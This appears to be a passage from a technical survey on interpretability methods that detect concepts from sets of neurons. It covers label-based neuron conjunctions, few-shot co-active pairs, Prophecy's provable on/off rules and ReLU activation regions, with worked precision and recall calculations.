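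### Sets of neurons with related labels

With 64 neurons there are 2⁶⁴ possible sets, or about 18 billion billion. A computer that tested a billion sets per second would need over 580 years to test them all. Dalal and colleagues therefore tested only sets of neurons that respond to related labels. For example, four neurons had "skyscraper" in their labels, so they tested every pair, every triple, and all four together.

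The table shows the results for most of these sets. Each percentage for a set is the share of images on which all its neurons exceed the threshold at once. The entry for neuron 22 at 40% is blank because the study lists the same value for 40% and 60%, probably by mistake.

| Label | Neurons | Target images, above 0 | Non-target, above 0 | Non-target, above 20% | Non-target, above 40% | Non-target, above 60% |
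|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 0 | 89.0% | 72.3% | 39.6% | 12.0% | 2.3% |
| Building | 0, 63 | 80.2% | 43.4% | 12.3% | 2.3% | 0.18% |
| Pillow | 3 | 98.2% | 61.3% | 28.2% | 7.2% | 1.0% |
| Pillow | 50 | 99.4% | 66.8% | 24.2% | 4.1% | 0.53% |
| Pillow | 3, 50 | 97.6% | 46.5% | 9.6% | 0.99% | 0.05% |
| Road | 48 | 100% | 76.8% | 47.9% | 18.8% | 3.8% |
| Road | 48, 51 | 97.1% | 44.6% | 17.7% | 3.5% | 0.70% |
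| Skyscraper | 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 21.9% | | 0.98% |
| Skyscraper | 54 | 98.7% | 70.4% | 26.9% | 7.1% | 0.94% |
| Skyscraper | 63 | 94.4% | 51.6% | 20.6% | 5.8% | 1.1% |
| Skyscraper | 22, 26 | 82.1% | 22.3% | 3.4% | 0.29% | under 0.01% |
| Skyscraper | 22, 54 | 97.2% | 47.4% | 7.9% | 0.47% | 0% |
| Skyscraper | 22, 63 | 96.9% | 36.4% | 5.5% | 0.45% | 0.01% |
| Skyscraper | 54, 63 | 96.1% | 37.1% | 5.6% | 0.62% | 0.05% |
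| Skyscraper | 22, 54, 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% | 0.23% | 0% |
| Skyscraper | 22, 26, 54, 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% | 0.87% | 0.02% | 0% |

Requiring all the neurons in a set to fire reduced false alarms in every case. At a threshold of zero, the four skyscraper neurons fired together on 13.1% of non-target images, compared with 54.9% for neuron 22 alone, while recall fell from 99.4% to 80.6%. If one image in ten shows a skyscraper, this raises precision from 17% to 41% and F1 from 0.29 to 0.54. Leaving out neuron 26 keeps recall at 95%, but precision is then only 27%. The drop in recall is approximate because, judging by the percentages, the group measured neurons 22 and 54 on 156 skyscraper pictures and the sets on about 900.

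The gains are smaller than they would be if the neurons' false alarms were independent. In that case, neurons 3 and 50 would both be active on 41% of images without pillows, but they are both active on 46.5%. At a threshold of 40% of the maximum, the observed rate is 0.99%, more than three times the expected 0.30%. Even so, the pair produces less than a quarter as many false alarms as the better single neuron at that threshold. The overlap also varies between pairs. Neurons 54 and 63 are close to independent at a threshold of zero (36.4% expected, 37.1% observed), while neurons 22 and 54 have more false alarms in common (38.7% expected, 47.4% observed).

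Raising the threshold of a single neuron also removes false alarms. Neuron 22 alone, above 20% of its maximum, has a non-target rate of 21.9%, compared with 29.1% for the three-neuron set with a threshold of zero. Without target rates for the higher thresholds, it is unclear which approach misses fewer skyscrapers. Using all four neurons with a higher threshold lowers the non-target rate to 0.87%. If one image in ten contained a skyscraper and only a tenth of those images passed, precision would still be 56%. However, recall could be too low for the detector to be useful.

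The sets did better on the annotated ADE20K photographs. At a threshold of zero, the five sets the group tested there had the five lowest non-target rates of all 33 labels, from 3.0% for the four skyscraper neurons to 12.5% for the pillow pair. The lowest rate for a single neuron was 14.8%. The skyscraper percentages fit a count of 26 false alarms among 864 photographs without skyscrapers, which would leave 186 photographs with them. The study doesn't report the target rate on ADE20K, but if the four neurons were active on 80.6% of those 186, as on Google images, their precision would be about 85%. This estimate suggests that a few neurons can make a fairly good detector even at a threshold of zero.

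### Combinations that the labels rule out

Choosing neurons by label makes the search manageable and the result easy to explain, but it probably misses useful sets. For example, a rule that admitted only neurons with confirmed labels would have excluded neuron 26. Its label, "skyscraper AND river", failed confirmation because only 77.7% of target images activated the neuron. But adding it to the other three skyscraper neurons removed more than half of their remaining false alarms and about 15% of their correct detections. Adding neuron 54 to neurons 22 and 63 removed only a fifth of the false alarms.

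A label also covers only part of what a neuron responds to. Neuron 54 was active on 91% of pictures of hedges as well as 99% of pictures of skyscrapers, and neuron 43 was active on 99% of pictures of mountains. Pairing neuron 43 with a neuron that is usually inactive on mountains might help detect central reservations, whatever the second neuron's label. Neurons with the same label may work less well together because they are more likely to share false positives. The study reports no sets of neurons with unrelated labels, so it doesn't show how much better they would be.

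Checking all 2⁶⁴ possible sets is impractical, but a computer could check the small ones against stored activations. The 50 active neurons form only 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and 230,300 sets of four. The best set would need testing on fresh images. It might lack an obvious explanation, as can happen with intersections of apparently unrelated SAE features, but its precision and recall could be measured just as well as those of a set chosen by label.

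### Other images, sound and text

Researchers have since used Concept Induction on other kinds of networks. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) applies it to classifiers of musical genres and instruments, and tests labels at 60% of each neuron's maximum activation. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) applies it to agricultural images, with a different reasoning program.

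The Kansas State group repeated its own procedure on two more datasets. Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues, in *Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks*, first used photographs from the SUN2012 collection and a different image classifier, InceptionV3. They confirmed labels for 32 of its 64 neurons, and 29 of these also passed the statistical test. The chapter recommends combining neurons with related labels but doesn't try it, and it leaves error margins for future work. (It also redefines "error margin" as the gap between the target and non-target rates, so a large margin is good in the chapter and bad in the 2024 study.)

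Six neurons in the SUN2012 network have the label "snowy mountain", so it would have been a good network for testing larger sets. Each of the six was active on 93% to 99% of target images and 41% to 68% of non-target images. If their errors were independent, all six would be active together on about 80% of target images and 2.5% of non-target images. The overlap among the skyscraper neurons' false alarms suggests that the rate on non-target images would be higher than this.

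For text, Dalal and colleagues trained a network to sort news items into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. They replaced the Wikipedia hierarchy with WordNet, a database of word meanings, and drew each neuron's labels from nouns distinctive of the texts that strongly activated it. For each neuron, GPT-4 then wrote 20 target sentences containing the label words and 20 sentences without them. Using half of these sentences, the group confirmed labels for 31 of 53 neurons. On the other half, 25 of the 31 still responded to at least 80% of target sentences, and for 23 of those the difference from non-target sentences was significant. One neuron labelled "software, code, internet" was active on 90% of target sentences and 20% of the others.

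Each of these percentages is based on only ten sentences, and the target sentences were easy to tell from the non-target ones. Eight neurons have a label made up of "Iraq", "Gaza Strip" and "Baghdad". For one of them, a sample target sentence describes a car bomb in Baghdad, while the non-target samples are about weather prediction and an Alzheimer's drug trial. A neuron that responds to any world news would pass this test. If all eight respond this way, requiring them to be active together would detect world news rather than Iraq or Gaza, because they would share the same false alarms. Distinguishing these possibilities would require non-target sentences about other wars and elections.

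## Detecting objects from pairs of co-active neurons after five examples

Dalal and colleagues had to label each neuron before choosing which ones to combine. A quicker way is to show the network a few images of an object and count which neurons are active together. In *Fast Concept Mapping* (2021), Clay and colleagues built detectors this way from as few as five images, without working out what any neuron responds to. The name comes from fast mapping, people's ability to link a new word to its meaning after very few examples. A journal version followed as *Development of Few-Shot Learning Capabilities in Artificial Neural Networks* (Clay, Pipa and colleagues, 2024).

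### Three networks in a maze

The images show a simulated 3D maze of rooms, as seen by an agent that moves through it. The group compared three networks, each of which encodes an image in 256 neurons:

- a curiosity-driven agent, which explores the maze and gets its reward for reaching situations it can't yet predict well
- an autoencoder, which compresses each image and reconstructs it
- a supervised classifier, which learns from labelled images to name the objects in them

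Only the classifier was trained with object labels. If five examples are enough to detect doors from the agent's neurons, the agent must have learned to encode doors without labels.

In *Learning Semantically Meaningful Representations Through Embodiment*, Clay describes an earlier agent trained in this maze on the game's own rewards. The agent has to find a "level door", which leads one floor up, and can collect blue spheres for extra time. Clay looked for the visual neuron whose activity correlated most with the agent's estimate of future reward. It spiked when the agent went through level doors or obtained other rewards, and many of the images that activated it contained doors or spheres. This neuron may well have a single meaning for the agent, something like "reward ahead", but using it to detect doors would produce false alarms from spheres.

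Sorting the images into six clusters by their activations has a similar limitation. Most images of level doors landed in the same cluster, but so did images of spheres and keys.

### From five images to ten weighted pairs

To build a detector for level doors, the researcher picks five images that show one and records which neurons are active on each. With 256 neurons there are 32,640 possible pairs. The method counts how many of the five images activate each pair, keeps the ten pairs with the highest counts, and gives each a weight. For a new image, it adds up the weights of the pairs that are present, meaning that both neurons are active. If the total, called the evidence, is high enough, the image counts as showing a level door. In symbols,

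E = Σ wᵢⱼ · sᵢ · sⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the pair of neurons i and j, and sᵢ is 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if it isn't.

In Clay and colleagues' example, six of the ten level-door pairs are present in a new image and give evidence of 0.66. If all ten pairs had equal weights that added up to 1, six of them would give 0.60, so on that scale the six pairs present weigh slightly more than average. A threshold of 0.5 would classify the image as a level door, but a threshold of 0.7 would not.

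A neuron counts as active on an image if the absolute value of its activation is above that neuron's own average. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on 3% of images and 0.01 on the rest. Its average is about 0.16, so it is active on 3% of images, while a threshold of zero would make it active on all of them. The method therefore ignores weak activations without needing a percentile chosen in advance. But the threshold is this selective only for neurons that respond strongly to a few images. A neuron whose activations are spread evenly around their average would be active on about half of all images.

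Taking the absolute value means that strongly negative activations also count. This suits networks whose neurons can output large numbers of either sign. For example, the largest outputs of the OLMo neuron that Gerstner and Schütze studied were negative. But if a neuron is strongly positive for one object and strongly negative for another, the method treats the two responses as the same event.

### A vote over small conjunctions

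Each pair is a strict conjunction of two neurons, but the detector is a weighted vote over the pairs, so it can detect the object even when some of its neurons are off. The evidence threshold sets how strict the detector is. If any single pair is enough, recall is high but there are many false alarms. If all ten pairs must be present, every neuron in them must be active. As Clay and colleagues raised the threshold, precision rose and recall fell, as expected.

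The size of the trade-off depends on how the pairs overlap. Ten pairs can involve as many as 20 neurons or as few as five. With five neurons and equal weights, two active neurons make one pair, three make three, four make six, and five make all ten. (Six pairs are also present in the level-door example, though other arrangements can produce that number too.) The table shows what happens if each of the five neurons is active on 80% of images with the object and 10% of images without it, errors are independent, and the object appears in 1% of images.

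| Evidence needed | Neurons that must be active | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 of 5 | 99% | 8.1% | 11% | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.86% | 53% | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.05% | 94% | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.001% | over 99% | 0.49 |

The strict conjunction misses two-thirds of the objects. If one neuron is allowed to be off, recall more than doubles and precision drops only slightly, so a vote is a good choice when individual neurons often miss the concept.

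In this special case, the pairs only count active neurons indirectly, so a weighted sum of the five on/off states could do the same job. A weighted sum can't always replace pairs that don't share neurons. Suppose a detector has two pairs, A with B and C with D, and either is enough. It accepts an image on which only A and B are active, and one on which only C and D are active, but rejects an image with only A and C, and one with only B and D. No weighted sum of the four states can do this. Both accepted images would need sums above the cut-off, and both rejected images would need sums at or below it. But the sums for the two accepted images add up to the total weight of A, B, C and D, and so do the sums for the two rejected images. A vote over pairs can therefore express rules that a linear readout of the same on/off states can't, but only if the pairs don't overlap too much.

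Clay and colleagues also varied the number of pairs and found that using more than two made little difference, probably because pairs overlap. If neuron A is active together with B, and B with C, then A and C must be active together too, so the third pair adds no information. Two pairs with no shared neuron imply four more, since four active neurons form six pairs. *Viviane Clay on Sparse and Meaningful Representations Through Embodiment* (2020), an announcement by the AI research company Numenta of a talk Clay gave there, describes the project's aim as finding a minimal set of co-occurring activations that represents an object. On this evidence, that set may be as small as three or four neurons.

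### What the test measured

For each object, the group tested the detectors on 250 images that show it and 250 that don't. They repeated the procedure with 100 randomly chosen sets of five examples, because five images can easily be unrepresentative. If all five show a door from the left, the most frequent pairs may reflect the angle more than the door. The average over the 100 sets describes the method fairly, but someone with only five labelled images has just one such set, so the spread between sets matters as much as the average.

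A balanced test set inflates precision and can also lead to the wrong choice of evidence threshold. When half the images contain the object, the detectors in the table above have an F1 of 0.97 if three of the five neurons must be active and 0.85 if four must be. When only 1% of images contain the object, F1 is 0.68 with three neurons and 0.83 with four. A threshold tuned on the balanced set would therefore be too low for the maze if the object is that rare there.

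### Why a sparse code needs few examples

The curiosity-driven agent has a sparse code, with only about 8 of the 256 neurons active on a typical image. The agent in Clay's earlier work also developed a sparse code. According to Numenta's announcement, nothing in that agent's training explicitly enforced sparsity, unlike the training of a sparse autoencoder.

Sparsity helps because it makes pairs unlikely to recur by chance. Eight active neurons form 28 pairs, less than 0.1% of all possible pairs. If each image activated eight neurons at random, the expected number of pairs active on at least two of five images would be only 0.24, so a pair that does recur is unlikely to be a coincidence. If a random half of the neurons were active on each image instead, each image would contain 8,128 active pairs, and about 31 pairs would be active on all five images by chance. These pairs could fill all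 ten places in the detector ahead of any pair related to the object.

Some real neurons are active much more often than others. The method counts pairs only on images that show the object, so the counts don't distinguish pairs that are typical of the object from pairs that are simply common. Suppose one pair responds to level doors and is active on 64% of the images that show one, while another responds to plain walls and is active on 60% of all images. In five examples, the expected counts are 3.2 and 3.0, so the method will often rank the wall pair higher. Dividing each count by how often the pair is active in general would correct this. It would need no more labels, since that frequency can be measured on any images from the maze.

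The neurons in Clay's earlier agent were also far from independent. Twenty directions in the activation space of its 256 visual neurons captured 86% of the variance. Neurons whose activations rise and fall together form recurring co-active pairs whether or not the object is present.

Clay and colleagues report that the method can identify objects from a single labelled image, and take this as a sign of how good the agent's encoding is. But with one example, every pair of active neurons has a count of one, so the counts can't rank them. If eight neurons are active, they form 28 tied pairs, and the ten used for detection are chosen from these. Detection can still work if most of the eight neurons respond to the object and not to the room around it, but this requires more of the encoding than using five examples does.

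### Single neurons, pairs and triplets

The same counting method works with single neurons or triplets, so the group could compare both with pairs. They show the results in a graph but don't say in the text which did best. Based on the arithmetic, pairs seem to be a reasonable compromise. The table is again based on the assumptions that eight neurons are active at random on each image, and that each neuron for the object is independently active on 80% of the images that show it.

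| Unit counted | Possible units | Expected to recur by chance in five images | Active on images with the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 256 | 2.3 | 80% |
| Pairs | 32,640 | 0.24 | 64% |
| Triplets | 2,763,520 | 0.01 | 51% |

Here "recur" means being active on at least two of the five images. A couple of single neurons would recur by chance, which matters because the detector has only ten places. Using pairs reduces this problem tenfold. Triplets reduce it further, but each is missing from half of the images that show the object, and there are 85 times as many to count.

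The gap between single neurons and pairs also depends on what the neurons respond to. If each neuron were active for only one object, single neurons would already be good detectors, and pairs would mainly lower recall. Pairs are useful when neurons respond to several objects, such as both doors and spheres. A vote over single neurons can also resolve some of this ambiguity, because a sphere may activate only a few of the ten neurons. The results for single neurons and pairs could therefore be close in a small code with much overlap.

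### Five examples and a fitted classifier

To compare counting with fitting, Clay and colleagues trained a support vector machine (SVM) on five images with the object and five without. A basic SVM is a linear classifier that chooses the boundary with the widest possible gap between the positive and negative examples. As with triplets, they plot the scores in the preprint but don't say in the text which method did better, so readers have to judge from the curves whether pairs have any advantage over a fitted classifier.

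Ten examples are very few for fitting 256 weights. A linear classifier in 256 dimensions can perfectly separate five images from five others even if the labels are random, as long as the points are in general position, which ten images almost always are. A perfect fit to the examples is therefore no evidence that the classifier has found the object. How well it works on new images depends on whether the widest gap between the two groups happens to lie in a useful direction. Pair counting has less freedom to fit arbitrary labels, because it never searches for a difference between two groups and never gives a pair a negative weight.

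On the other hand, the SVM can use information that pair counting ignores. Its five negative images can show that a common wall pattern is not evidence for a door. Like any probe on raw activations, it can also use negative weights and the strength of an activation. Five negatives are probably not enough for this, though. The images most likely to fool a level-door detector show other kinds of doors. If these make up 5% of the images without a level door, there is a 23% chance that five random negatives include at least one. Choosing the negatives deliberately would greatly help the SVM but would not help the pair method.

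A fitted linear probe should improve relative to the pair detector as the number of labels grows. With thousands of labels, the probe can estimate each of its weights reasonably well. More examples also make the pair counts more accurate, but the detector still can't use evidence against the object.

The group also compares the pair method with the classifier's own readout, the final layer that turns the activity of its 256 neurons into object names. That layer learned from over 7.9 million labels according to one part of the preprint and six million according to another. Even the lower figure is 1.2 million times the five labels the pair method gets, although the readout's labels cover all the objects and not just one.

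When the pair method runs on the classifier's neurons, it also benefits from those millions of labels, because they shaped the neurons whose activity it counts. The method only needs the five examples to pick out a distinction the network already learned in training. On the agent's neurons, the five images are the only labels used. A good result there is more impressive and closer to the usual situation in interpretability, where the researcher wants to detect a concept that nobody trained the network to name.

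## Rules over on and off neurons that imply a network's output

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) introduced rules that detect a property of the network's own output, such as "the network classifies this image as a 6". Unlike Clay and colleagues' detectors, which ignore evidence against an object, these rules can require some neurons to be off as well as others to be on. Because the output is a mathematical function of the input, a computer can sometimes prove that a rule has no exceptions, whereas nothing guarantees how Clay and colleagues' detectors will behave on a new image. The method became known as Prophecy.

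### On and off conditions in one rule

A rule, or decision pattern, names a set A of neurons that must be on and a set D of neurons that must be off. All other neurons can be in either state. If N(X) is the activation of neuron N on input X, then X follows the pattern σ when

N(X) > 0 for every N in A, and N(X) = 0 for every N in D.

Let F(X) be the network's output and P the property of interest. The rule is valid if

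for every possible input X, σ(X) implies P(F(X)).

The implication holds in one direction only. A valid rule detects P with perfect precision, but its recall can be very low because many inputs with property P may not follow the pattern.

Off conditions can express things that a set of co-active neurons can't. For example, Inception v1 has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. A rule that requires this neuron to be on and a wheel neuron to be off would detect cats better than the neuron alone, although it would miss a cat sitting next to a car. Like a plain conjunction, such a rule is a weighted sum of on/off states, with a weight of −1 for each neuron in D.

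An off condition often adds little evidence, though. Suppose a neuron is on for 1% of inputs with a concept and 10% of inputs without it. Requiring it to be off keeps 99% of the correct detections but also 90% of the false alarms, so the ratio between them improves by a factor of only 1.1. Each extra neuron in the earlier worked example improved the ratio by a factor of 9.5. Off conditions are most useful when the neuron is usually on for the false alarms that the other neurons let through.

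### Regions in a layer and regions in the input

Gopinath and colleagues illustrate their method with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two layers of two neurons:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b), d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b)

The network chooses class 1 if c is greater than d. In the pattern "a on, b off", b is zero, so c is 0.5a, which is positive, and d is zero. The network therefore always chooses class 1 when this pattern occurs. The inputs that produce the pattern are those where x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, which form a wedge in the plane.

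The wedge is convex, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The inputs matching a pattern also form a convex region if the pattern fixes the state of every neuron feeding into the ones it names. With those states fixed, each ReLU either passes on its sum unchanged or outputs zero, so every neuron's sum is a linear function of the input. Each on or off condition then cuts the input space along a flat boundary, and the inputs that satisfy all the conditions form a convex region. Gopinath and colleagues call a valid rule of this type an input property.

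A layer property specifies whether certain neurons in one layer are on or off and places no conditions on earlier layers. It defines a convex region of that layer's activations because "above zero" and "equal to zero" are linear conditions. In the input space, it may be a union of many convex regions, one for each combination of on and off neurons in earlier layers that produces the pattern. For example, a neuron that adds ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(−x − 1) is on when x is above 1 or below −1 and off in between, so the single condition that it is on corresponds to two separate input regions.

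Layer properties are useful for detecting concepts because they can group inputs that share a concept but look very different. When Gopinath and colleagues drew sample images for rules about handwritten digits, the images for each input property looked alike, while layer properties grouped the same digit written in different ways.

### Finding rules and proving them

One way to find a rule is to start from the full on/off pattern of a single input and remove the conditions that aren't needed. The algorithm first checks that the full pattern implies the output property. It then drops all the conditions on the last layer, then those on the layer before, and so on until the implication fails. It then restores the conditions it dropped last and tries to remove them one by one. In the small network, the input (1, −1) turns a and c on and b and d off. The conditions on c and d are unnecessary,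 but the one on b is needed, because at (4, 3) a is on and the network chooses class 2.

Relaxation is slow because it needs a proof at every step. The other method learns rules from data. Gopinath and colleagues run many inputs through the network, record which neurons in a layer are on, and fit a decision tree that predicts the output property from these states. Each branching point tests one neuron, so each path from the root to a leaf is a conjunction of on and off conditions. They keep only the "pure" paths, which have no exceptions among the recorded inputs, and rank them by support, the number of recorded inputs that follow the path.

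A program called a solver can then check a rule by searching for an input that follows the pattern but lacks the output property. The rule is valid if the solver proves that no such input exists, and refuted if it finds one. The solver may also run out of time, since the problem is NP-hard and a large network has many possible combinations of ReLU states. The 2019 experiments used the solver Reluplex, and later experiments used its successor, Marabou.

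When the solver refutes a rule, Gopinath and colleagues try to repair it by adding every neuron in the layer that has the same state on all the supporting inputs, then running the solver again. If that fails, they fix the whole layer to its pattern on one supporting input, and if that fails too, they discard the rule.

### Minimal patterns

In *Finding Input Characterizations for Output Properties in ReLU Neural Networks*, Dingliwal, Pareek and Arora (2020) call a pattern minimal if it implies the property but would no longer do so if any one of its neurons could be either on or off. Removing unnecessary conditions makes the rule shorter and makes it apply to more inputs.

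A minimal pattern isn't always the shortest or most general one. In the small network, "a on, b off" is minimal and covers a wedge of 90 degrees. But "c on" is also a valid rule for class 1, because d is always off when c is on. This rule has one condition instead of two and covers everything the network assigns to class 1, a wedge of about 158 degrees. Relaxation didn't find this rule because it drops later layers first.

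Relaxation can also fail at the start. Dingliwal and colleagues trained a network with 22 hidden neurons to predict diabetes from the medical data of 768 people. Of the roughly 4.2 million possible on/off patterns, only 127 occurred in the training data. They took one person per pattern, and for 53 of the 127, even the full pattern did not imply the network's prediction. The boundary between the two predictions ran through the set of inputs that share the pattern, so people with identical patterns could get different predictions. For these inputs, the prediction depended on how strongly the neurons were active as well as on which ones were on.

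Their solution adds a condition on the input itself. Within a full pattern, the difference between the two output scores is a linear function of the input, g(X). They drop neurons as long as the actual difference stays above g(X) − ε, where ε is a small allowance, and then require g(X) to be at least ε. The difference is then always positive, which guarantees the prediction. A larger ε lets them drop more neurons but makes the extra condition stricter. With a suitable ε, the new rules covered more training examples than the original method's in 50 of the 127 cases, equally many in 41 and fewer in 36. However, the new rules depend on this input condition as well as on which neurons are on.

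### How many inputs a rule covers

Gopinath and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They used one of its 45 networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and gives one of five advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or "weak left". From 384,221 inputs, they extracted about 45,000 pure rules across five layers. Most of these rules cover few inputs. The 14,047 rules for the third layer cover about 80% of the inputs, but only 22 inputs each on average. In the fifth layer, the 776 rules for "weak left" cover an average of five inputs each.

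The most general rule, in the fifth layer, detects "clear of conflict" and covers about 109,000 inputs, or 28% of the total. The solver could prove it only after two rounds of strengthening, which fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, so the proved rule was quite different from the compact one the tree had found. Gopinath and colleagues also broke the layer rule down into separate convex regions of the input. They proved 3,600 of these, at about a minute each, but the regions covered only 5,532 of the recorded inputs, or about 1.5 per region.

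A proved rule can speed up other proofs. To show that every input in some range leads to "clear of conflict", the solver can show that the range leads to the rule's pattern of on and off neurons and that the pattern leads to this advisory. For one safety property, this cut the proof time from 31 minutes to 7.

They also tested a network with ten layers of ten neurons on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. Half of the 22 input properties they list cover fewer than 20 images. The layer properties do much better. A rule over six neurons in the seventh layer detects "classified as 0" and covers 5,333 images, when each digit has only about 6,000. (Two other layer rules supposedly cover nearly 20,000 images each. A valid rule for one digit could not cover so many unless the network misclassified most of them, so these figures are probably mistakes.)

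In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) built a single pattern for each digit across all the hidden layers, rather than looking for many rules. They include a neuron as "on" if it is active on at least a share δ of the digit's training images, and as "off" if it is inactive on at least that share. Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern, which makes it stricter. The table totals their counts across all ten digits on 10,000 test images, using a network with 256 neurons per layer.

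| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of following another digit's pattern | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 | 97.9% | 97.5% | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 | 99.7% | 78.2% | 0.88 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 | over 99.9% | 29.2% | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 | 100% | 7.8% | 0.14 |

The detector with δ = 1 has the highest F1, but at that setting Geng and colleagues could construct inputs that follow the patterns of any two digits at once. With δ = 0.99, they used a solver to prove that no input can follow two patterns, and that the network classifies every input that follows the pattern for 1 as a 1. This pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. Some recall is therefore lost at the setting with a proof, but the proof applies to every possible image, not just to a test set.

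The method worked less well on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. No pattern with δ = 1 existed for this dataset, and the proofs covered only inputs close to individual images. Using δ = 0.90, Geng and colleagues could rule out one particular wrong class for three of seven images, for all changes of up to 0.12 to each pixel value.

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, then removed unnecessary neurons from such class patterns. Their basic algorithm drops one neuron from the pattern at a time and restores it if the proof fails. In one slice of the ACAS Xu inputs, this raised the pattern's coverage of the "weak left" region from 26% to 32%. VGG-19, an image classifier, was too large for the solver, so they could only estimate which neurons a minimal pattern needs.

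### From on and off to numerical thresholds

The original rules use a threshold of zero for every neuron. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a version of the tool that can also learn conditions of the form N(X) ≤ v or N(X) ≥ v, where the decision tree chooses v. A rule can set both a lower and an upper limit on a neuron, so it can pick out one range of activations, like the ranges that La Rosa and colleagues labelled separately. Numerical thresholds also work in layers without ReLU, where zero may have no special meaning.

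Two example rules come from an MNIST network whose last two layers have 32 and 10 neurons. An on/off rule for the digit 2 requires seven neurons in the 32-neuron layer to be on and eight to be off. It has 95% precision and 18% recall on test images. A rule with twelve numerical conditions in the 10-neuron layer detects the digit 5 with 100% precision and 78% recall.

This difference is only weak evidence about thresholds, because the rules concern different digits and different layers. The 10-neuron layer has as many neurons as there are digits, and the rule for 5 requires neuron 5 to be above about 2,200 and every other neuron to be below some limit. These neurons probably hold the network's scores for the digits, in which case the rule is nearly the same as the network's own method of choosing an answer. A fair comparison would fit both types of rule to the same digit in the same layer.

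The solver proved the rule for 5 in 15 seconds. For the on/off rule, it excluded six of the nine other digits and ran out of time on the other three. These proofs are also narrower than the definition of a valid rule suggests, because they cover only inputs whose pixels and activations lie within the ranges of the supporting training images. If a proof fails, the tool restricts the activations to those of a single image, and as a last step restricts the pixels to that image as well. The last step always succeeds, so a "proved" rule may cover just one known image.

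### From the network's decision to a human concept

Even a complete proof only links the pattern to the network's decision, which may differ from what the input shows. Gopinath and colleagues took an image of a 1 that their network had classified as a 2 and derived a rule from its on/off pattern. The rule describes a whole region of similar images that the network also classifies as a 2. It therefore predicts the network's decision without error, but every image it covers may show a digit other than 2. Geng and colleagues also show a test image labelled 7 that they say follows the proved pattern for 1, although their counts for that pattern include no such image. The image looks like a 1 to a person, so the label may be wrong.

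A proved rule's precision for the human concept therefore equals the network's accuracy on the inputs that satisfy the rule. The diabetes network is right about 81% of the time, so if it is equally accurate on the people a rule covers, a rule that perfectly predicts the answer "diabetes" will be wrong for about one in five of them. Such a rule is useful for explaining the network's decision, proving further properties or reaching the answer sooner, but it isn't needed just to find out what the network decided, since the output already shows that. In one experiment, Gopinath and colleagues used rules from an early layer to skip the rest of an MNIST network on some images, which cut running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 99.0%.

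The labels in the decision-tree method don't have to come from the network. A researcher can label images by whether they show a dog and fit a tree to those labels instead. According to Gopinath and colleagues, earlier work with Prophecy did this for human-understandable features. However, a solver can no longer check the rule, because there is no formula for "shows a dog". The same problem arose with a model that predicts noise levels from airfoil measurements. A rule for "the prediction is nearly right" can't be proved, since nobody knows the right answer for every possible input. The researchers had to use the condition that the prediction stays within a certain range instead.

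Without a proof, the evidence for a rule is statistical, and it is weak if the rule has little support. A rule that is correct on all five of five new inputs could still have a true precision as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. Success on the inputs used to fit the tree is even weaker evidence, because the method discards every rule that has an exception among them.

Gopinath and colleagues looked for rules that predict whether CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, will correctly tell cars from trucks. They used 263,168 activations per image but only 497 images, about 350 of them for fitting. The main rule for correct answers had perfect precision on the fitting images and covered 92% of the correct cases. On the test images, its precision fell to 67%. The reported percentages imply that CLIP was correct on 100 of the 149 test images, which is also 67%, so the rule did no better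 than predicting "correct" every time. The main rule for errors had a test precision of 36%, when 33% of the test images were errors. Gopinath and colleagues see potential in these rules, but with so many activations to choose from, a decision tree can easily separate a few hundred images by chance. Numerical thresholds make this easier still, because 350 images allow up to 349 possible thresholds per neuron, compared with one for an on/off condition.

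Recorded patterns can also help flag inputs on which a network may be unreliable. Prophecy's monitoring mode checks a new input against rules for correct and incorrect classifications in several layers, and marks it uncertain if the two kinds of rules tie. A simpler monitor could flag any input that follows none of the recorded class patterns. With Geng and colleagues' proved patterns for MNIST, where no image can follow two patterns, it would flag 2,161 of the 10,000 ordinary test images, or 22%. The looser patterns with δ = 1 would reduce this to at most 2.5%, but would probably also let more unfamiliar images through.

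## Regions of activation space where neurons share the same on and off states

Prophecy's rules specify the states of only some neurons. In a ReLU network, a pattern that specifies the state of every neuron defines a single region of inputs on which the network is linear. In September 2022, researchers at the AI company Conjecture proposed that groups of neighbouring regions might have clearer meanings than single neurons. A method published in 2024 again used partial patterns and chose the neurons by comparing similar images.

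### How ReLU neurons divide a space

A ReLU neuron with two inputs is on to one side of a straight line in the input plane and off to the other. Each further neuron adds a line. The nth line crosses each earlier line at most once, so it passes through at most n existing regions and cuts each of them in two. Eight neurons therefore create at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 37 regions, so at least 219 of their 2⁸ = 256 conceivable on/off patterns can't occur for any point in the plane. The trading firm Jane Street illustrates the eight-neuron case on its blog.

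More inputs allow more patterns. If a layer has eight inputs and eight neurons that each apply ReLU to a different input, all 256 patterns are possible. With more than two inputs, the boundaries are flat surfaces instead of lines, and the regions are called polytopes, some of which extend to infinity.

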